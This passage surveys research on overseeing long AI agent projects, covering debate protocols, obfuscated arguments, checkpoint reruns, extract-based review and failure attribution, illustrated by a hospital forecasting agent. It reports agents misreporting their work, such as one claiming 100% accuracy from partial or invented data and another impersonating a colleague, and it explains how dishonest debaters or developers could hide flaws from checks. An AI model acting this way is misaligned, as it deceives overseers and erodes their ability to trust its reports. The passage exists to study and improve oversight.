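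In theory, local checks can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge needs. In one of its protocols, an AI defending an answer writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and an opposing AI names one step that is wrong. The judge reads only the step's location, its stated result and its two inputs. This takes about log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation of s steps, which is 14 bits for 2,000 steps and 23 for a million. A random sample that small would almost certainly miss a single error.

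Every step in that calculation is a simple logical operation with two inputs, and the protocol assumes debaters with unlimited ability. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is closer to real projects because it allows steps that need human judgment, and an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The main result is that the number of human judgments doesn't have to grow with the length of the work.

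Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that the flaw is clear. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters judge whether the flaw is clear, and nobody has to judge the other studies. Alice wins if the share of raters who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

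The result holds only under demanding assumptions:

- Alice has to write out her reasoning in enough detail that a person with unlimited time could check all of it.
- The debaters must be able to predict accurately what people would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may credit AI systems with too much ability.
- People's judgments may vary, but they have to be sound on the whole. The paper leaves open what happens if people are reliably wrong about some questions.
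- The result can't be too sensitive to small changes in many judgments at once. If every judgment's probability shifts slightly, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times as much.

The number of human judgments grows with K², so debate saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, or about 45 for 2,000 steps. For a fixed K, the number of judgments is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the project. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires millions of human judgments on the disputed step. The proof doesn't try to keep that number small, so it isn't a forecast of how many judgments debate would need in practice.

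Chen and colleagues object that debate depends on uncertain assumptions about the debaters. The two systems must be equally able and have the right incentives, one of them must tell the truth, and lies must be harder to tell than to refute.

In the hospital project, a good critic would solve two of the supervisor's problems. Bob could pick out the decision to drop the records, which a 5% sample would probably miss, and explain why it mattered. Instead of spending 300 hours learning the project, the supervisor could ask for a table of incomplete records by hour of admission. It takes experiments to find out whether people judge well when they see only the excerpts that debaters show them. Bob also can't raise a problem unless he thinks of it. A copy of the agent that made the decision may regard it as routine, and even an AI with a strong incentive to find faults may not know that night staff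 fill in forms late.

### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

An AI can sometimes tell that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened when people tried debate on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

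One example of the problem uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false, but can't work out enough about the factors to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting each range, the honest one still can't say where the mistake is.

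The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a correct argument by saying that it contains a mistake she can't find. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the false one. Barnes and Christiano don't think the number example would defeat debate, because a judge might see that factors are much harder to find than flaws in an ordinary proof. They found no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics, where the honest ones were long and fragile too. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

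Suppose the hospital's forecast looks too low to Bob, based on thousands of forecasts he has seen, but he can't tell which of the 2,000 decisions is to blame. He can only say that each has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a good forecast. Experts often have well-founded beliefs that they can't break into steps for a layperson to check, and these beliefs are hard to use in a debate.

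Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can't reliably find flaws, people can trust a large argument only when random checking would have found a flaw. Either the argument is small enough to search, or it holds unless it contains many flaws. Ordinary spot checks also work well in these two cases. The two researchers believed that neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

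The 2023 protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out everything so that Bob can search it. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every piece works. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a fault

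In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. A person judges the final claim. Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more when the error is larger.

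Suppose Alice makes a false argument with ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being wrong. Alice will most likely pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, his estimate there will be off by about one point. She therefore earns very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

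But Bob can also defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about each of many parts. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

Their example of a stable argument concerns a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If there are 12 studies, eight are favourable, and overturning two of those would remove the majority. If someone picks the two at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A less stable argument might have 100 steps that must all be right. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion is again certain to fail, so ρ is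 100.

Alice loses if her only argument is unstable, even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones, and rejecting both is safer. The current version of their paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

The hospital agent's argument for its forecast would probably be fragile if it depended on every step being right, including how the agent handled incomplete records. Alice could strengthen it with evidence that doesn't share this weakness, such as a second forecast that keeps the incomplete records and a comparison with the ward staff's nightly counts. Bob might then doubt each piece of evidence a little and still accept the conclusion.

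The theorem would be hard to apply directly. In the proof, the computing Bob needs grows about eightfold with every part Alice adds at a given level, so she can use only a few parts at a time. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, where d counts the rounds of splitting in the theorem, the reward can be as low as 1/256 of a point when the last judgment is worth up to one point. Noise in training could easily outweigh a reward that small.

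When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented *Prover-Estimator Debate* to other alignment researchers, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, add that existing debate protocols have no good way of combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions. They also doubt that human judgment is reliable on questions without clear criteria, such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Leading people to a question through debate doesn't help much if they tend to get that question wrong.

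### Saving the state before each step

One of the protocols from 2023 suggests a more mechanical way to make steps checkable. Alice states the full configuration of a calculation at its halfway point, which is everything needed to continue from there. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. For 2,000 steps, 11 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, with the configuration before and after it. The judge doesn't need to know how the calculation reached that step, because the configuration before it contains everything the step can use.

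An agent's working state includes the messages the model can see, its files and notes, the data, the software versions and any replies from outside services. If the harness saves all of this before each step, a computer can repeat any step in isolation and compare the result with the log.

Training a neural network suits this kind of check particularly well. It consists of many small adjustments to the network's numerical settings, and developers usually save copies of those settings, called checkpoints, along the way. An inspector who has two successive checkpoints and the data used between them can rerun that stretch and see whether she arrives at the second checkpoint. The developer should first give her a checksum for every checkpoint, so that it can't substitute different checkpoints after learning which stretch she picked.

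A random sample would probably miss a single falsified stretch, but machines do the rerunning, so the inspector can check every stretch if she can pay for the computing. She can run the stretches at the same time on different machines, because each starts from its own checkpoint. An exact match may be impossible, since different chips can round numbers differently. She would then have to allow a margin of error, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within it.

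An agent's work is harder to rerun than a training run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the harness has to save the random numbers too, or the supervisor has to repeat a step several times to see whether the recorded choice was typical. Websites and colleagues may reply differently the second time, so the rerun has to use saved copies of their original replies.

Rerunning a step can show that the agent invented a result or that someone altered the log, but not that the agent chose well. By month five, the hospital's saved state already contains the wrong data, so a rerun from that point would start with that data. Sound steps guarantee a sound result only if the starting point is also sound and every step meets the standard that matters, which for most of the agent's choices is human judgment.

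Saved states also let the supervisor measure how much a decision matters. She could restore the state from month one, keep the incomplete records and rerun the rest of the project. If the forecast for winter nights rose sharply, she would know that the decision deserved her attention, even if she had no opinion yet about which treatment was right. Testing 20 decisions spread evenly over the project would take about as much computing as ten complete runs, because each rerun repeats half the project on average. Testing all 2,000 would take about a thousand runs. The reruns need much less computing if the later code works unchanged on the new data and the agent doesn't have to redo its reasoning.

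### What the hospital could arrange in this way

The hospital could also divide its project into stages, with written agreements on what each stage requires of its input and guarantees about its output. For the cleaning stage, the guarantee might be that admission counts for each ward and each hour stay within 1% of the raw records. A program could test this, and the test would fail if the night admissions had been dropped. A reviewer of the forecasting stage could then rely on the guarantee instead of studying months of data cleaning.

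Suppose the project has 20 stages of 100 decisions each, and learning the whole project takes 300 hours. A reviewer could learn one stage in 15 hours and judge all its decisions in another 10, so 20 reviewers could cover the project in 500 hours in total. Without the agreements, each reviewer would need to spend 300 hours learning the whole project before the 10 hours of judging, and the total would be 6,200 hours.

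These savings depend on the agreements covering the right things. If nobody thought to require a count of admissions by hour, the cleaning stage could meet every agreement and still pass on misleading data. The agreements may also need revising as the work goes on, just as the agent's plan may. The table shows how far different parts of the project could be arranged so that local checks suffice.

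| Part of the project | How to make it checkable | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large calculations | Save inputs and outputs, then rerun them or use Freivalds's test | Whether the inputs were right |
| Cleaning the data | Save the records before and after each step, with counts by ward and hour | Whether a change in the counts matters |
| Sorting thousands of written notes by diagnosis | Sort each note several times, take the majority and sample the results | Mistakes that every run shares |
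| Choosing the forecasting model | List its assumptions and have a second AI contest them | The assumption in dispute |
| Deciding what to forecast, and whether past winters are a guide to the next | No local check is available | The whole question |

Even a partial rearrangement could let the supervisor review every decision that needs human judgment, instead of a sample. Suppose that programs could fully check 1,700 of the 2,000 decisions, leaving 300 for her. If she still needed 300 hours to learn the project and six minutes for each decision, reviewing all 300 decisions would bring her total to 330 hours, 20 more than her original review of 100 random decisions.

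## How much context a reviewer needs

Much of the case against spot checks depends on the assumption that the hospital supervisor spends 300 hours learning the project. If a page of extracts were enough to judge each sampled decision, she could review all 100 within a week. Researchers have used film reviews, programming puzzles, novels and short stories to test how well people judge part of something without reading the rest. Since 2025 they have run similar tests on the logs of AI agents, mostly with AI models as reviewers.

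### One step of an argument

Ought, a research organisation, hoped that people who knew nothing about a field could one day spot-check complex arguments by experts in that field. It tried a small version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An employee read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then supported the claim with subclaims, each backed by short quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotations against the case.

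Each judge saw one step of this argument, without the review or the other steps. Some judged whether a subclaim followed from its quotations, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim with no argument were guessing, and got 20 of 51 right. When judges also saw subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. Those figures come from the most favourable way of combining the judges' ratings, which Ought chose after seeing the data. Another way gave 55% correct. With only 49 claims, the 69% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

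Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and gave most steps an average rating above 50% even when the claim was false. Requiring every step to pass guards against this, but it also rejects more sound arguments as they get longer. If judges wrongly rejected one sound step in ten, an argument with four sound steps would fail 34% of the time, and one with 100 would almost always fail.

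A supervisor can learn more from the false claims that got through. Under one way of combining the ratings, nine did, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one case the subclaims established that Ebert wrote about a film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite a ban in China. Judges accepted that he was glad its political message was spreading, but he was pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The second person couldn't point out the gap, because Ought allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation from the review could show that something was absent from the argument.

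Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations were accurate but misleading, because they called the activists "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it fairly clear that they were immature adults (one was a college graduate), but the clues were too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation.

The decision to drop incomplete patient records has the same problem. An extract showing the agent's code and its reason, that the records had missing entries, would be accurate. But the reviewer would have to notice that nobody had checked which patients the records belonged to.

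A stricter test might well have gone worse, because Ought's employees chose claims that suited short arguments and some participants judged more than one step of the same argument. But Ought expected better results with larger arguments, clearer instructions, and rebuttals that let the second person explain a flaw as well as quote the review.

### Taking over from a stranger

In another experiment, listed as relay programming on Ought's *Factored Cognition* page, people could see all the earlier work but had little time to absorb it. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle of the kind people solve by writing a short program, then handed it over to a newcomer who had only the shared document to work from.

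The groups found the puzzles hard to solve. One organiser later said the choice of puzzles, the mix of people or the software might have been the cause, so the experiment gives no reliable figure for how much worse a relay does than one person working alone. It does suggest where the time went. Newcomers to a long document didn't know where to look, and if their predecessors hadn't recorded what they had tried and what should happen next, the newcomers had to work it out again. Over time the participants developed a shared shorthand, and the organiser came to favour deciding first what each part of the work should return to the rest.

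A reviewer who opens an agent's log in month five is in a similar position. Her job is easier in one respect, because she has to judge the next step but doesn't have to come up with it.

### Summaries of summaries

Novels are a better test of how distant parts of a long work depend on each other. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need almost seven hours to read such a book before judging a single summary. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting judgments this way would cost over 50 times as much as their own method.

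In their method, the model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. They also gave the model summaries of what came before, to supply some context. A person comparing two candidate summaries had to consider only the text being summarised, which might be a passage or a few summaries from the previous layer. The model learned a lot from these local judgments, and training on only the first part of each book worked about as well as training on all parts. Reviewers could also trace an isolated fact in the final summary back through the layers to the original passage.

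For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, a score some human summaries also received, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. Its summaries of whole books also scored clearly lower than its work on any individual step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. Reviewers judged each step against its immediate input, so an accurate summary of a mistaken summary counted as good work. The hospital supervisor does the same if she approves the forecasting model in month five on the assumption that the data are sound.

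Some of the mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its output described a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected more trouble with books in which an early detail turns out to matter much later, as in a mystery. They also worried about themes that build up through many small hints, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary. An agent's log could have both problems. For example, a remark in month one that most of the incomplete records came from the night shift might turn out to matter much later.

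Wu and colleagues also had another model answer questions about stories using only the summaries. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers, it scored 18.5 with the shortest summaries and 21.0 with the more detailed layer below them. The best earlier system, which could search the full text, scored 32.0. The systems differed in other ways, so what the summaries left out may explain only part of the gap.

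GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, whereas current models can process a whole novel. Developers therefore have less reason to split work to fit the model's input limit, but a human reviewer still can't read everything.

### Extracts chosen by someone who has read everything

A supervisor could also let others who know the whole project choose what to show her. Debate is partly based on this idea, and researchers have tested it with hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words.

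The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read each story, argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, and support it with up to three quotations. The 194 judges could open the full story for only 90 seconds, enough to read a few hundred words. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

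In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, a difference small enough to be chance. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%.

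A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with questions from the same source. Their judges read the debaters' arguments but saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The software marked these quotations as genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. The judge could question both sides and decided when to end the debate, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

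Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. They were right 74% of the time in comparison sessions with a single "consultant", who was assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story, or fewer than 1,000 characters. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous.

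Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from the earlier studies. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Judges could ask for clarification. They also had to rely on the debaters, whereas Parrish's judges could skim the story and pay little attention to the arguments.

The two groups also asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments don't help someone who already has the right quotations. Michael and colleagues studied judges who depend on an unreliable expert, and found that adding an opponent helps them. The second study had no group of judges who saw the quotations without the arguments, so its result doesn't contradict the first. In both sets of experiments, people could judge hard questions fairly well when someone who knew the whole story picked out short passages for them.

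The choice of passages matters a great deal, because a random 3.5% of a story would usually miss the sentences that settle a question. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave those sentences out, and human consultants who did so deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong judgments with a consultant, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest one. A supervisor who lets the agent under review pick the extracts is in the same position as that judge. Even if the agent isn't trying to deceive her, it will show her what it considered relevant, and if it thought the incomplete records were unimportant, it won't mention the night shift.

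Judges can still decide wrongly when each side has an opponent. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest side had overlooked usable evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. Judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. The researchers also introduced the single consultant only partway through the study and used a somewhat different mix of people, though the result held up in their partial checks for this.

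When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges scored about the same in debates (78%) as with a single consultant (80%). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, often repeated itself and was poor at defending wrong answers. That result is now old, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate between AI systems beat a single AI consultant for both human and AI judges. Its human judges were right about 70% of the time. However, the claims were about disputed public matters such as COVID-19, on which judges had their own views, so the study is weaker evidence about judging a hidden text from extracts.

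### An agent's report and its log

A supervisor is more likely to receive the agent's own final report than any other extract. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much such a report conceals. They studied two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper.

One problem they found resembles the hospital's. They secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the systems' test data wrong at random, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. It had sometimes used only part of the data or made up its own. The finished papers didn't always mention this, and without that information a reader would have seen only an excellent score.

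Luo and colleagues then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of flaw. They assembled 200 projects for each kind, half with the flaw and half without. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with the full logs and code. Its accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, about chance, and 74.0% with the logs and code added. The table shows the share of flawed projects it caught and, in brackets, the share of sound ones it wrongly flagged.

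| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 67% (52%) | 87% (42%) |
| Letting test data leak into training | 47% (56%) | 83% (22%) |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% (44%) | 76% (29%) |
| Reporting only the runs that looked best | 32% (25%) | 67% (27%) |
| All four | 47% (44%) | 78% (30%) |

An auditor can't detect the last of the four flaws from a paper that describes only the winning run, and needs a list of every run the agent tried. A reviewer whose spot check drew the winning run would also miss the flaw without that list, however thoroughly they examined that run.

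Even with access to everything, the auditor raised many false alarms. If the same rates held for single decisions and five of the hospital supervisor's 100 decisions were wrong, the auditor would catch about four of them and also flag about 28 sound ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right. The test was in some ways easier than a real audit, because the auditor was told which flaw to look for and given rules for detecting it. The researchers had also planted some flaws by hand, including most or all of the data leaks, and edited the logs to match.

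Later studies agree that reviewers can't see what a report leaves out. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that AI reviewers who read only a paper couldn't tell if the agent had invented some of its experiments. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests the effect by inserting faults into correct agent runs without changing the final reply. An AI judge that saw only the user's request and the reply flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the sound ones. A judge instructed to check each step caught all the faults and raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs. This result is unusually clean, but the faults were artificial and the study used two fairly small models, one of which couldn't tell good runs from bad.

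Extracts can also misstate their sources. ProReviewer is an AI system that reviews scientific papers and logs its evidence as it reads. In *ProReviewer* (2026), two people checked 120 of its comments on 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the comments, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper under review. The system had misread tables or added explanations that the paper didn't give. Someone who compared the comments only with the log would have found almost nothing wrong. Verbatim quotations gave Michael's judges some protection from this.

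### More of the log is not always better

Despite these results, giving a reviewer the whole log has a drawback, because long logs are hard to judge, even for AI models that can read them in seconds. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that AI evaluators' accuracy was fairly stable on records of up to about 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The evaluators also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long series of otherwise successful steps. When *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked seven models to find the step that had caused a run to fail, they also did worse on longer runs.

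People have trouble too. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When they had a detailed list of its steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had large effects. A later display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could be a disadvantage for a supervisor, who may stop looking sooner.

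A careful reviewer can do well with enough time. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained annotators read the complete records of 20 web-research tasks, including the web pages the agents had used, and checked about 8,800 actions and claims. They agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ought's judges, who saw only single steps, disagreed far more, though they were answering a different kind of question. Each annotator needed 25 to 50 hours for the 20 records, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per record.

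### What the extract has to contain

The user's instruction is short but essential context for a reviewer. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested an AI judge on records of computer tasks, pairing some with the right instruction and others with one that the agent's work didn't quite match. When the researchers withheld the instruction, the judge called 98.9% of both groups successful. It could detect that the agent had finished a task, but not whether it was the task the user wanted. The hospital's reviewer would similarly need to know that the forecast is for planning beds on the busiest nights. If it were for the annual budget, dropping a few night admissions might be harmless.

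A reviewer may also need to see what happened after a decision. *TRAJDEBUG* examined 331 errors that occurred in failed runs but didn't cause the failures, and found that the agents later repaired 62% of them. A reviewer who saw only the original step would count the repaired errors as errors in the finished work. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compared how an AI judge ranked an agent's actions before and after it could see the rest of the run, and found that actions moved by 3.3 places on average. In a simulated household task, the judge gave the agent much more credit for opening a microwave once it saw the agent heat a mug in it. The second ranking was clearly better in this case, though a change in ranking doesn't by itself prove an improvement.

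For the decision to drop incomplete records, a good extract might contain the purpose of the forecast, admission counts by ward and hour before and after the step, and a list of later steps that used the cleaned data. A reviewer who had never seen the project could spot the missing nights within minutes. But an agent that regarded the step as routine wouldn't include the counts, so an opponent with access to the whole log might have to supply them, or the reviewer might have to ask for them.

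An extract is much less useful when the evidence is spread thinly over the project, or when the fault is an omission. For example, 200 choices that each lower the forecast slightly would be hard to convey in a short extract. Judging whether past winters are a guide to the next one may also depend on things the agent noticed in dozens of places and never wrote down together.

Good extracts would also shorten the review. If each took half an hour to prepare and read, the context for all 100 decisions would take 50 hours instead of 300.

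None of these experiments involved a months-long project. The web-research records covered about 155 actions each. If reading time grew in proportion to the number of actions, a full reading of a record 100 times as long would take 125 to 250 hours, which makes the hospital's 300 hours look plausible. But the time might grow faster, because a reviewer has to keep more earlier choices in mind as the project goes on, or more slowly, because she learns how the agent works.

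## Where errors enter long agent runs and who finds them

A supervisor could read less if she knew where in a project serious errors were likely to occur. A random sample works well for measuring many unrelated slips, but it will probably miss a single early mistake that later work builds on. Researchers have begun to read failed runs in full to see where they went wrong, and to test whether AI models can pick out the decisions that matter.

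### Ninety-five failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together on questions or programming tasks. A separate copy of Claude read each log in full and recorded where the failure began, how it spread and what might have stopped it. The researchers define the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

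In the 88 runs from the larger of Wang and colleagues' two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the bad result was two-thirds of the run. They note that *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, reports a similar pattern. The decision to drop incomplete records, made in the first of six months, would be a typical case.

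The first error was usually in a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the wrong information and reused it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A 5% sample of the run's 98 actions would contain five actions and have a one in twenty chance of including the name change. But it would almost certainly include a turn in which the agent was waiting, and a supervisor who read that turn would probably ask whom the agent had written to.

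The agents were poor at catching errors. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 of these runs, an agent had the evidence in front of it and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

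Agents or tools detected a problem in 29 runs, often because the system was repeating itself. None of the responses fully removed the wrong information. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

This partly helps a human reviewer, because the evidence is often in the log. But only 32 of the 68 runs had that evidence in the log when the agent made the mistake. In the others it appeared later, so a reviewer who saw only what the agent knew at the time would have missed it.

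### How far to trust the early-error finding

This result is partly due to the definition of an origin as the earliest fault that contributed to a failure, which tends to favor early faults. The records were also required to list one main fault per run, so they could hardly show a failure that built up from many small slips, like the 200 choices that each lower the hospital's forecast by 0.1%. In 26 runs, a second, unrelated fault also reached the final result.

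The runs were also short. In the larger collection, the median length was 33 steps for one system and nine for the other, so 18% of the way through is about the sixth step or the second. Nobody has shown that the same proportion holds for a six-month project. Because every run in the study failed, the study also can't measure how often agents make an early mistake and recover. Wang and colleagues haven't yet had people check Claude's records.

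If the pattern did hold, it would be a reason to sample the early decisions more heavily. In the hospital's project, half of the decisive errors would come from the first 360 decisions. If the supervisor used 50 of her 100 checks there and 50 on the rest, her chance of drawing a single decisive error would rise from 5% to 8.5%. Using all 100 on the first 360 would raise it to 14%, but she would have no chance of drawing an error made later.

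Early decisions also take less background reading to review, because fewer decisions come before them. A reviewer who starts in the first week doesn't have to catch up on 300 hours of work. However, she may not know how important a decision is until she sees what the agent later builds on it.

### Which of these faults a random sample would find

Wang and colleagues sorted the origins by kind. The table's last column is an inference, since they didn't test random sampling. It assumes a project long enough for a 5% sample to be useful, such as the hospital's, and a reviewer who checks each sampled decision carefully.

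| What went wrong first | Share of the 95 runs | Would a 5% random sample probably find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong choice, though the agent had adequate information | 42% | No, unless later decisions show its effects |
| An invented fact, result or check | 26% | Not a single case, but probably a habit of inventing things |
| A misread or overlooked observation | 11% | No, and the reviewer would have to reopen the source to recognise it |
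| A fault in passing work between agents | 8% | Yes, if it gave the team the wrong task and the reviewer has the original request |
| A faulty tool or outside system | 8% | Yes if it fails often, no if it fails once |
| A defective brief | 4% | No, because decisions that follow the brief will look right |

Spot-checking makes it unusually easy to find errors in how a task was passed on. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the user's question or a different question. Nearly all the team's later work was on the wrong problem, so a reviewer could see the mistake from almost any step.

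Wang and colleagues also judged which kinds of control would have detected each fault and been able to act on it. An independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored would have done so for 74% of the failures. The figure was 67% for fixing the task's requirements and limits at the start, 43% for checking beliefs against the outside world before acting on them, 33% for human review, and 21% for tests. These are opinions about what would have helped, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

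The most direct remedy was often a simple rule. In 20 runs, the rule was to record where each stored fact came from, which would have blocked most of the inventions. A program could check the hospital's whole log for missing sources, so the supervisor wouldn't need to use any of her 100 reviews to find them. She would still have to check whether the sources supported the claims.

Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state from just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the problem was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, and the agents would have repeated it.

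### Naming the step that caused a failure

If an AI model could read a whole log and name the decision that made the project fail, a supervisor could go straight to it. Researchers call this task failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two measures researchers use to score it. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the model names the exact step that annotators marked as the cause. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names a step by the right agent, even if it is not the exact step.

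*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Wang and colleagues later drew most of their runs from it. To locate errors, Zhang's team tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The ranges below cover shorter and longer logs under different test conditions.

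| How the model read the log | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| One step at a time | 26–35% | 7–26% |
| By repeated halving | 30–52% | 7–24% |

The model was better at identifying the agent at fault when it read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step where the error occurred when it read the log in smaller portions. On the longer logs, no method identified the right step more than 9% of the time. A random guess in a 33-step log would be right 3% of the time.

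Those results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The closest update is from Wang and colleagues, who gave copies of Claude detailed instructions and had them record each fault's history. The step Claude identified as the origin matched the one people had marked in 45% of 88 runs, and was within one step of it in 59%. The comparison is inexact because people had marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while Claude looked for the earliest contributing fault. In 37 runs Claude chose an earlier step than people had, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

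The human labels also have a problem that makes scores on the longer logs less meaningful. In 26 of the 58 longer runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the agent coordinating the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators had attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the web-browsing agent. A random sample of the agents' decisions would probably not reveal a crash like this, because the crash wasn't an agent's decision, but comparing the final answer with the last few log entries would reveal it.

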